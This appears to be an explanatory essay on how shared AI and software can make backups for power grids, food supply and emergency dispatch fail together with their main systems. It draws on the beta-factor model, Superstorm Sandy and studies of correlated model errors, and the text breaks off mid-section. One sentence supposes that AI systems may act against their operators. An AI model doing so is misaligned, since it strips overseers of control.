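# AI-managed infrastructure as a shared point of failure in catastrophe backups

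## Redundancy, independence and common-cause failure

A backup is a second system that can do the job of a main system that stops working. Hospitals keep diesel generators in case the power grid fails, and governments store grain in case a harvest fails. A backup protects people only if it does not fail together with the main system. This is getting harder to check because power grids, food logistics and emergency dispatch are adopting software and AI that the main system and its backup may share.

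In April 2025 the grid failed across Spain and Portugal, which together have about 60 million people. Hospitals ran their emergency departments on backup generators, went ahead with only the most urgent operations and, in some cases, shortened dialysis sessions (Euronews, 2025). Care got worse but did not stop, because the fault was in the grid and did not affect the generators or their fuel.

In October 2012, Superstorm Sandy cut power to more than 8.5 million people in 21 states, according to *The Long Road to Recovery*, an account of the storm's effects on health. Bellevue Hospital in Manhattan had put its generators on high floors, out of reach of floods, but its fuel pumps were in the basement, a block from the East River. The hospital had enclosed the pumps in flood-resistant chambers after a hurricane scare the year before. During Sandy, an estimated 17 million gallons of water came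 in through the loading docks, and the fuel stopped flowing. *What caused generators to fail at NYC hospitals?*, a CBS News report, describes National Guard troops carrying fuel to the generators for two days before the hospital moved out more than 700 patients. Reporters wrote that account within days of the storm, when nobody yet knew whether water had breached the chambers. Still, the same storm clearly cut off both grid power and the fuel supply to the backup generators.

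### The vocabulary of shared failure

**Redundancy** means having more than one system able to perform the same function. **Independence** means that the failure of one system does not make the failure of another more likely. Bellevue had plenty of redundancy but very little independence in a flood. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary counts equipment as independent only if it is unaffected both by the operation or failure of other equipment and by the effects of the event for which it is needed. It is easy to meet one condition and overlook the other, as at Bellevue, where the generators could run without the grid but only if the basement stayed dry.

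**Diversity** means performing the same function by different means, so that one flaw does not affect all of them. The IAEA's examples include using different working principles, manufacturers and design teams. Pairing a diesel generator with a bank of batteries, rather than with a second generator of the same model, provides diversity. Engineers use diversity to get independence, but it does not always achieve it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs for the same task still failed together more often than would be expected by chance.

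Three further terms describe how systems come to fail together.

In a **common-cause failure**, several systems fail because of a single cause, though not necessarily in the same way. Hurricane Sandy knocked out the grid and separately cut off the fuel supply to Bellevue Hospital's generators. The IEC, which sets international electrical standards, says in a note to its definition that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective.

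A **common-mode failure** is a common-cause failure in which the systems fail in the same way, usually because they share a design or component. NYU Langone, another Manhattan hospital, had seven generators, all on higher floors and only a few years old. Their fuel tank was in a watertight vault. By the hospital's account, the surge broke into the vault, where sensors detected liquid and shut the generators down. The extra generators provided no backup because the same signal stopped all seven.

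In a **cascade**, the failure of one system brings down others that depend on it. After Sandy, filling stations often had gasoline in their tanks but no electricity to pump it, so even an undamaged station could be unusable. Ambulances ran short of fuel, as did nurses trying to drive to work. Of the 172 hospitals in the disaster area that answered a survey for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Emergency Preparedness and Response During Superstorm Sandy* (2014), 29 reported a fuel shortage that substantially affected patient care.

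Cascading and common-cause failures need different remedies. A generator at the filling station breaks the cascade, but an eighth generator at NYU Langone would not have helped if it relied on the same fuel vault. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction for services that come to depend on shared automated components. They caution that two services failing at once does not show that one brought down the other. In practice, the two categories overlap. The IAEA lists an unintended cascading effect among the single causes that can produce a common-cause failure, and the NYU Langone case could be described either way.

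### What a shared cause costs

The nuclear industry led the effort to quantify common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method in wide use is the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say it is the de facto choice because IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes it.

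Take a system and its backup, and suppose that each fails with probability Q. The **beta factor**, β, is the share of a system's failures that come from causes it shares with its backup. Each system's failure probability then splits into a shared part, βQ, and a private part, (1 − β)Q. Both systems fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail for private reasons at the same time. Adding the two routes gives

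P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The sign is "approximately equal" because the sum counts twice the tiny chance that both routes occur together.

If Q is 0.01, each system fails one time in a hundred. If the two share no causes of failure, β is 0 and the formula reduces to Q², or 1 in 10,000, which is the figure people have in mind when they feel safe with a backup. If a tenth of each system's failures have shared causes, β is 0.1. Shared causes then contribute 0.001 and independent failures contribute 0.000081, for a total of 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. Each system still fails one time in a hundred, but the two are nearly eleven times more likely to fail together.

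| β | System and one backup both fail | System and two backups all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,050 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 999 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The right-hand column assumes that the shared cause disables all three systems. With no shared causes, a second backup makes total failure a hundred times rarer. When β is 0.1, a second backup barely reduces the probability of total failure, because the shared cause keeps it at or above βQ however many backups are added. An organisation that has reached this minimum should spend its money on removing shared causes.

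β is usually unknown for rare events. The best data come from nuclear plants. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes what nine countries have gathered from 202 reactor units, almost half the world's total. A group of similar components in one plant suffers about 0.01 common-cause events a year, so the owner of a single group would wait about a century to see one, even though the count includes cases in which components were only impaired. Diesel generators account for 394 of the events, and in 36 of those every redundant generator failed at once.

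The database holds 10 events for digital control equipment, and all the redundant components failed in 5 of them. That share is far higher than for diesels, but ten events are too few to make it alarming. Chatri and colleagues sensibly plan to study these events for qualitative lessons. The more basic problem is that, according to the IAEA, no generally recognised method exists for quantifying software reliability, so any precise β for two AI systems would be a guess.

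People can lower β through careful design and operation, or raise it through carelessness. In the nuclear data, when every redundant component fails, the dominant cause is human action in design or operation, and manufacturing defects matter less.

The formula also uses one Q for both systems, although a national grid and a diesel generator operate differently. The grid runs all the time, and everyone notices when it stops. The generator sits idle, so its Q should be the chance that it fails when needed. Data on failures that cross from one type of equipment to another would help, but the nuclear database has only nine such events, which tend to involve electrical power systems, diesel generators or piping that runs between systems. The arithmetic above therefore shows how strongly shared causes matter, but it is not well suited to predicting how often a particular city will lose power.

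### Failure given the catastrophe

A **catastrophe fallback** is a system that people keep to deliver a basic service such as power, food or rescue when normal systems are down over a wide area. The right measure of its worth is the probability that it fails *given* that a catastrophe has happened, not its everyday failure rate, because people turn to it only after a catastrophe.

In the beta-factor model, a backup can be much more likely to fail when the main system has failed than it is overall. With Q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the backup fails 1% of the time overall, but about 11% of the time when the main system has failed. The main system's failure makes a backup failure more likely because a shared cause may be at work. The β of 0.1 is an average over every kind of failure, from a blown fuse to a hurricane, so it does not represent catastrophes specifically.

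Suppose floods cause 1% of power cuts, and a generator fails in 40% of those but in only 1% of other power cuts. Its overall failure rate is then about 1.4%. A manager reading the maintenance log would conclude that the generator is very reliable, and would learn almost nothing about how it performs in floods.

The 40 is invented, but it is close to a figure from Hurricane Sandy. Of the 69 hospitals in the HHS Office of Inspector General survey that lost utility power during the storm, 28 (41%) said their backup generators were not a reliable power source. The hospitals were reporting on themselves, and "not reliable" can include problems short of total failure, so the figure does not estimate how often generators stopped. It does suggest that backups did much worse in the storm than their ordinary operation would lead anyone to expect. The IAEA warns that a fault in a backup may stay hidden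 until a test or a real emergency, and a generator test on a dry day does not show whether the generator would work in a flooded basement.

Which catastrophes, then? Four kinds matter here, and each can reach a fallback along with the system it is meant to replace.

Nuclear war would destroy power plants, ports and control centres. Smoke from burning cities might also block sunlight for years and cause harvests to fail on several continents at once. A country that normally imports food after a bad harvest would then find its suppliers short as well.

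A severe solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives currents through long power lines, which can damage large transformers over a wide area. It also degrades the satellite signals that many systems use for timing and navigation.

In a large cyberattack, the attacker deliberately looks for the shared weakness. Failure probabilities estimated from ordinary wear and tear are then of little use, because the attacker chooses the cause of failure.

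AI systems may malfunction or act against their operators. If the same AI is part of both the main system and the fallback, both may fail at once. Sienicki and Sienicki, who write about this hazard, define the chance of avoiding permanent ruin as a probability conditional on the catastrophe occurring. They also do not assume that layers of protection fail independently, because the layers can share infrastructure, institutions, information and models.

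### The argument for low-tech fallbacks

The worry that software erodes the independence of backups predates the current wave of AI. In *A Rubicon*, a 2018 Hoover Institution essay, the security specialist Daniel Geer starts from the claim that "the wellspring of risk is dependence". He argues that extra copies of a system protect well against slow mechanical decay but poorly against an intelligent opponent, because every copy has the same vulnerability. He adds that the old manual mechanisms almost never shared failure modes, while the software replacing them almost always does. This is a judgement from experience, and he gives no failure data for it. Geer concedes that manual methods are often inefficient but considers that a small sacrifice for robustness. Whether it is small depends on how many ordinary failures the software prevents.

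Applied to AI and to catastrophe fallbacks, the case runs as follows.

1. **AI is becoming part of both main systems and backups.** Both become AI-managed, which means that AI makes the routine decisions, or that people make them by relying on AI output they cannot readily replace. If AI enters only the main system, a shared AI failure is not a problem.

2. **AI systems share causes of failure.** Products with different names may rest on the same underlying model, the same training data or the same cloud provider. In the terms of the formula, this premise claims that AI raises β.

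3. **Catastrophes trigger those causes.** A flaw that two systems share does no harm in a disaster that leaves it dormant. The war, storm or attack has to set it off, for instance by cutting a connection that both systems need or by creating conditions unlike anything in their training data.

4. **People lose the ability to take over.** Manual operation, which means running a system with people and local controls and without automated decisions, is the last resort when the automation fails. It depends on practice. During Sandy, nurses who were used to infusion pumps had to count drips by hand, and one hospital taught crash courses in manual procedures in the middle of the storm because its newer nurses barely knew them.

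5. **So operators should keep some fallbacks free of AI and networks.** The word "some" matters. AI can also lower Q, the chance that a system fails in the first place, and beyond a break-even point that gain outweighs the damage from a higher β.

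## What AI now does in power grids, food supply and emergency dispatch

The argument for low-tech fallbacks starts from the claim that AI is becoming part of both main systems and their backups. Adoption surveys are weak evidence for this. In a survey by S&P Global, a financial data company, 35% of energy and utility companies described generative AI as "fully integrated" across the organisation, and respondents expected the share to reach 49% within a year. That answer may refer to a chatbot in the billing department, so it doesn't show whether AI has any control over circuit breakers.

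### A scale of reliance

It is more useful to ask how much authority people have given the AI.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts | Estimates a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand | Decide how to respond |
| AI recommends | Proposes an action, such as sending a particular ambulance | Accept or reject each proposal |
| AI acts within limits | Takes routine actions inside bounds that people have set | Adjust the bounds and handle exceptions |
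| AI acts without review | Takes actions that nobody checks | Find out afterwards, if at all |

An organisation may be unable to do without an AI that has no power to act. A system is AI-managed if the staff could not do the AI's work themselves in the time available if it suddenly stopped, even when a person signs off every decision.

The California ISO (CAISO), which also coordinates grid reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating equipment out of service, and another 200 for transmission equipment. Analysts have to check that the grid can spare each item. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, estimates that this takes them roughly 40 hours for each day of outages, or five full shifts. CAISO's AI tool now analyses the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes a night, comparing them with past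 outages and flagging anomalies. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the tool, so he has a commercial interest in it, but his account is specific about what the tool does.

If the tool failed, CAISO would need much of that analyst time back. That would mean a difficult week if the same analysts were still on staff. But if CAISO had let the team shrink because of the tool, or if requests had tripled because the tool could handle them, reviewers would have the final say over requests that nobody had time to check. Khuhro reports no such cut in staff. The tool's place on the scale would be the same in either case, so a label like "human in the loop" is little help in judging how serious a failure would be.

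Habit can have the same effect as a staff cut. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, an essay by the security analyst Anna Corsaro, describes operators who get used to recommendation tools and gradually leave the real decisions to them. This is plausible, but Corsaro offers no case or measurement. Utilities may also struggle to notice this shift. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. Without that record, a utility would have trouble showing how often its staff disagreed with the system's recommendations.

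### Power grids

Power stations have to generate electricity at almost the moment people use it. Grid operators keep the two in balance in stages.

1. The day before, they forecast demand for each hour from the weather, the calendar and past consumption. They also forecast the output of wind and solar farms.
2. They schedule enough power stations to meet the forecast, plus a reserve in case the forecast is wrong or a large plant breaks down.
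3. During the day, software recalculates every few minutes which plants should produce more or less, and sends out instructions.
4. From second to second, automatic controls deal with whatever imbalance is left. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency drops below its target of 50 or 60 hertz, and controls at the power stations raise output.

Much of this was automatic long before machine learning. Most frequency controls follow fixed settings, as do the protective relays that disconnect damaged equipment in a fraction of a second.

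According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, most AI tools that energy companies have tried or deployed make predictions, for instance of demand or prices. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity load in Texas, lists two current uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other detects unusual market prices. A much longer chapter covers potential uses. ERCOT wants machine learning to advise operators in real time, but warns that large language models are not reliable enough for critical applications without expert oversight.

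Grid operators use a forecast to decide how many power stations will be running when the day begins. If it badly underestimates a cold snap, they may have too few of the plants that take hours to start. Reserve capacity covers ordinary errors, and an experienced operator can see when a forecast looks wrong. An older statistical model can also stand in for the new one if somebody has kept it running.

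AI mistakes are easier to recover from in maintenance. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI to spot equipment problems early, and the New York Power Authority has used it to find overgrown trees in drone images. A tree the AI misses may cause a power cut months later, but crews can still inspect the line on foot.

Fault isolation gives software more authority. When a branch falls on a local line, automatic switches can cut off the damaged section and supply the remaining customers from a neighbouring line. Utilities have automated this within limits for years, using fixed rules and network calculations and often no AI. But a utility could acquire AI through a routine software upgrade without deliberately choosing to. *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), describes an analysis of how vendors are building AI into the main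 families of grid software, including those that monitor equipment and track outages. These products are part of a utility's operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves.

Assistants for control-room staff are the newest use. According to a white paper quoted by the American Public Power Association, running the grid in real time demands ever more attention and abstract reasoning from operators, and many of them are considering AI for that reason. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported in July 2025 that CAISO was piloting such an assistant, and it was in daily use by 2026.

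Other projects are at an earlier stage. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections, a task far removed from live operation. Security rules also slow progress. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US energy laboratory NLR, describes an assistant meant to run on a utility's own premises, even on a laptop, because the laboratory interprets the North American grid security rules as prohibiting cloud services. Khuhro reports that researchers at another national laboratory think a compliant cloud version is possible. If they are right, one barrier to control rooms using the big cloud companies will weaken.

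#### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The commission was worried about hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, whose headline on the order also quotes a warning of "growing dependency". The companies must also submit their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and say whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI.

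The known uses of AI by New York utilities are modest. They include maintenance, outage prediction, customer service and a National Grid project to find spare capacity for large new customers. None of them lets AI control a breaker, so the warning is mainly about uses that utilities are moving toward.

The inventories, due in mid-November, should be far better evidence than company surveys, but they could still mislead in two ways. First, the commission defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. An old statistical demand forecast could qualify, so a long list would not prove that AI use has surged recently. Second, two utilities could both truthfully answer "generative AI" while renting the same model from the same company. To judge whether the utilities' tools are independent, the commission would need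 to know whose model each tool runs on, and whether the plan for restarting the grid relies on it.

#### Restarting a dead grid

Engineers call that restart a black start. Most large power stations need outside electricity for their own pumps and fans, so operators begin with a few plants that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones. They use these to energise a line to a bigger plant, then reconnect customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay matched. Spain did this in April 2025, with help from its power lines to France and Morocco.

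None of the AI deployments above carries out any of these steps. Operators work from written plans and rehearse them. There is an indirect overlap, because vendors are building AI into products that include the outage-management systems utilities use to track repairs. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, goes further in its "Control Room of the Future", where AI would assist with switching, emergencies and restoration while people kept manual control. Khuhro rightly presents this as a vision. AI is clearly in use in the main grid system, mostly for forecasting and advice, but its use in restarting a grid is a projection. AI is even further from use in hospital generators, since a simple switch that detects the loss of mains power can start them.

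### Food supply

A supermarket replaces most of its fresh food every few days and has little room to store more. Replenishment software decides what to order, using a calculation that in its simplest form is

order = expected sales + safety stock − stock on hand − stock already on its way

If a shop sells 40 cartons of milk a day and needs an order to cover three days, its expected sales are 120 cartons. The software adds a safety stock of 20, subtracts the 50 cartons on the shelf, and orders 90, since no cartons are already on the way.

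Grocers keep safety stock because forecasts are sometimes wrong. Better forecasts let them keep less, which saves money and reduces waste. But if machine learning lets a shop cut its safety stock from 60 cartons to 20, the stock covers half a day of sales instead of a day and a half. A better forecasting tool therefore leaves the shop less time when the tool stops working, and a chart of who approves which decisions would not show this dependence.

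Grocers have also given software more authority than grid operators have. A chain with 500 shops and 20,000 products in each has ten million stock levels to watch. Staff could not approve that many orders one by one, so they set limits and review exceptions. Warehouse software records which pallet is in which bay and directs the people or robots that fetch it. If this software fails, workers may struggle to find the food and load the right lorry.

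Competing grocers often buy these programs from the same few companies, such as Blue Yonder, RELEX and SAP. A ransomware attack on Blue Yonder in November 2024 affected both Morrisons and Sainsbury's in Britain. Shoppers normally use a rival supermarket as a backup, but supermarkets that share a software supplier can be disrupted at the same time.

It is harder to tell how much of this is AI, because vendors use the label for everything from neural networks to decades-old statistical methods, and a forecasting module that learns from data may run alongside a warehouse module that follows fixed rules. We can safely conclude that food retail depends on shared software and that machine learning does part of the forecasting, but not that AI runs the food supply.

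Emergency food stocks do not depend on AI today, since grain in a silo needs no forecast and does not spoil quickly in a power cut. However, their distribution shares software with shops, and will share more AI as that software changes. In Switzerland, for example, private companies hold the compulsory stocks of staple foods. This keeps the food fresh, because firms can rotate it through their normal business, but releasing the stocks in a crisis may involve the same warehouses, lorries and ordering systems that the crisis has disrupted. A government could avoid this by planning in advance to use army trucks and paper lists.

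### Emergency dispatch

When someone calls an emergency number, a call taker usually follows a script to find out where the caller is and what has happened. Computer-aided dispatch software then suggests the nearest suitable ambulance, fire engine or patrol car, and a dispatcher sends it. The software has traditionally based this suggestion on fixed rules and vehicle locations. Newer products add AI that transcribes and translates calls, sorts them by urgency or proposes which unit to send.

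Most of these tools only make recommendations. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, software monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a probable cardiac arrest. The dispatcher was free to ignore the alert. Some American dispatch centres go further and let an AI voice agent answer their non-emergency lines, where a mistake is least likely to kill anyone. The agent can take a report of an abandoned car, for example, and pass the caller to a person if the matter turns out to be urgent.

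It is uncertain how widely AI has been adopted. Corsaro writes that emergency centres "rely on AI-assisted triage", but names no centre and gives no figures. "Rely" is a strong word here, because call takers can ignore the tool and continue with the script.

Dispatch centres are more likely to become truly dependent on AI for translation. A centre that adds machine translation while keeping its telephone interpreters has a second way to understand callers. If it later cancels the interpreters to save money, it depends on the machine translation, even though no one has given the AI authority to act. If the translation then fails, a call taker may be unable to learn the address.

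Dispatch also has the backup most likely to contain the same AI as the main system. A reserve call centre has to take over within minutes if fire or flooding closes the main one. Its staff need familiar screens and current maps, so it makes sense to build it as a copy, with the same dispatch software and the same vendor's additions. A software fault could then stop both centres at once, and their staff would have to write addresses on paper and read them out over the radio. Any centre that has adopted AI and copied its whole system already has AI in both the main system and the backup. It is not known how many centres have done this, or how badly they would cope without the AI.

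### Is AI itself critical infrastructure?

If enough essential services come to depend on the same AI, governments might protect the AI industry as they protect power and water. American law defines "critical infrastructure" as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. AI is not an officially recognised sector, but *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges the president to make it one.

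ARI uses four tests from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. A sector must provide common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing frameworks must fail to manage its risks, and it must benefit from the coordination that designation brings. ARI's best argument is that a handful of companies build the models other industries use, so a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it, and no single customer can defend against that.

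ARI makes a weaker case that disruption would be debilitating. Much of its evidence is about use, such as a 2024 survey in which 64% of US federal employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week. People who use a tool every day may still be able to manage without it. Judging by the deployments described here, a sudden loss of AI would leave grid operators with worse forecasts and slower reviews, a much smaller problem than a blackout. Losing the software that orders food would be much more serious, but most of the harm would come from losing the whole ordering system, whether or not it contained AI.

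ARI's definition of an AI sector covers organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop or run AI, and leaves energy, water and transport as separate sectors. This largely avoids the objection that AI in a control room already falls under grid security rules, so a new sector would only add a second regulator. The definition includes model developers, the companies that a utility regulator has least power to question.

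Designation would also bring asset mapping, which might be its most useful result. New York's commission can ask utilities what they use, but it does not regulate supermarkets or call centres. A federal agency that looks across sectors could find out whether a grid operator, a grocer and an ambulance service all depend on the same model.

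## Whether different AI systems fail independently

Suppose such an agency found that the grid operator, the grocer and the ambulance service all used different models from different companies. The second premise of the argument for low-tech fallbacks, that AI systems share causes of failure, might still apply, because models from different suppliers could still fail on the same occasions. People have to measure whether such products fail together, and software engineers began doing so in the 1980s.

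### Programs written separately

N-version programming is a method for making software reliable. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Two-version systems have controlled the wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

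In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program checks a set of radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

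Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Capable programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same few hard parts of the problem. Students at both universities shared some of these mistakes, and the student with the most experience of real-time programming made several that others had also made. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

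Knight and Leveson offer another possible explanation, which is that testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared. If so, careful testing makes each system fail less often (a lower Q) but increases the fraction of failures that are shared (a higher β).

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. This dispute makes it useful to repeat the experiment with very different programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They combined five agent products, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations,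 of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case entry test.

| | 27 programs by students (1986) | 48 programs by AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

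The excess over chance looks smaller for the agents than for the students, but this does not mean the agents fail more independently, because one very poor program accounts for most of the 115 coincident failures expected by chance. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, about three coincident failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, and there were 419.

Most of the coincident failures come from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that can enclose three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is far too big when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in products from competing companies. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent products that Ron and colleagues could compare, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

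Ron and colleagues also calculated how every possible trio of programs would perform under majority voting. The mean number of failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the gain comes from outvoting the single worst program, which contributes 218 of the 387 failures and is outvoted by any two sound partners. When two of the three programs share the circle mistake, voting doesn't correct it. The trios that did fail did so on about 416 inputs on average, almost as many as the 419 on which the mistake causes a failure.

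The two findings are consistent. Voting removes the private failures, which are the (1 − β)Q term in the beta-factor model, and leaves the shared ones. The figure of 131 is a good result for an organisation that wants fewer everyday errors, but voting does much less for one that needs a backup against shared failures such as the circle question.

A broader experiment suggests that different suppliers are still worth having. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. Five versions from the same model achieved only 24% of that improvement. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the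 model, and rewording the request made almost no difference.

Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures are more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, but their evidence is weak. A stronger correlation there would be a problem for catastrophe fallbacks, which have to work in extreme conditions. The study's score for coincident failure, which is zero when failures are independent, rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. But the score grows with the number of tests as well as with the strength of the correlation, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. That difference alone would raise the score to about 3.

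### Models that agree on wrong answers

Researchers have studied whether language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, make the same mistakes when answering questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer on questions both got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers would not count. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The pairs agreed about 60% of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, which covered 349 models and usually had more options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

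Using models from different companies does not always protect against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

They also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for a shared developer. A buyer who picks the best model for the main system and the second best for the backup might get an unusually similar pair. Flaws in the questions could explain part of this, because when the official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on an answer that the leaderboard marks wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where the failures of stronger models were more distinct from those of other models. They counted failed tests rather than choices among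 a few listed answers, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other, but it is not yet a general rule that better models fail alike.

Two unrelated models might give the same wrong answer because it is a tempting one. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and counted only the agreement beyond what this would predict.

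To predict which pairs would fail together, the researchers collected each model's replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compress together than separately. Compression software saves space by finding repeated patterns, so a large saving suggests that the two models build text in similar ways. The most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs, 0.086 against 0.167 on a scale where 0 is chance. The relationship is modest, but it had the same direction on all ten benchmarks. A purchaser could use this kind of measure to screen candidates for a backup before any of them fail, but would probably not find an independent one, because even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

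Forecasting is closer to what grid operators and grocers use AI for. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Each pair of models' errors, measured as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

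The method itself produces some of the correlation in these figures. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because the calculation subtracts the same outcomes from both. The human range comes from earlier research, so it is an uncertain basis for comparison, and the models date from the time of GPT-4o, several generations ago. A simpler and more persuasive result is that all three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If a forecaster and its backup share such a bias, averaging their forecasts will not remove it.

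Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for situations in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models with shared parts, and so make the same mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region planted with a single crop. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation about 20% received none, roughly the share expected from five or six firms with unrelated rankings. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, in which case the models were correct to rank them low.

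The experiments above show that separately built models can share weaknesses, at least for language models and the code they write. They do not show how many essential services rely on the same few models.

### Distribution shift

AI systems from two companies that share no staff, code or servers can still fail on the same day. Both companies train their models on past data, which may not include the kind of catastrophe the systems later face. This mismatch between training data and the conditions in which a model is used is called distribution shift, and it can be a shared cause of failure.

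Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically why more models may not help. Some errors come from random choices during training, and a developer can vary these by training again. Others come from gaps in the data. If a type of case makes up a fraction p of all cases, and a dataset contains n independent examples, the chance that the type is missing altogether is

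P(missing) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Forty years of records have a 67% chance of not including a winter so severe that it comes once a century (0.99 to the 40th power). If they don't include one, every model trained on those records lacks the example, whoever built it. Reducing the chance to 1% would take about 460 years of records. Hourly data don't help much, because 350,000 hourly readings still cover only 40 winters.

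The mathematics describes a worst case, in which the rest of the data gives no information about the missing event. Real models may be able to extrapolate from milder winters or from other countries. Evidence from electricity demand and from weather shows how well they do this.

#### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

When offices and factories closed in spring 2020, electricity demand stopped following the calendar patterns that forecasts rely on. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) describes how the daily pattern of weekday demand in France and Italy came to resemble a Saturday's.

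*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) compared three methods that work quite differently: a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a support vector machine (which fits a function to past examples). In most cases, all three missed the new pattern because they used the same inputs, none of which showed that people were staying at home. Retraining on recent observations made almost no difference, and the random forest's error was 8.20% both before and after. Data on people's movements offered a better remedy because it gave the models new information. A utility that kept one of these methods as a backup for another would have gained little, because both would have lacked the same information.

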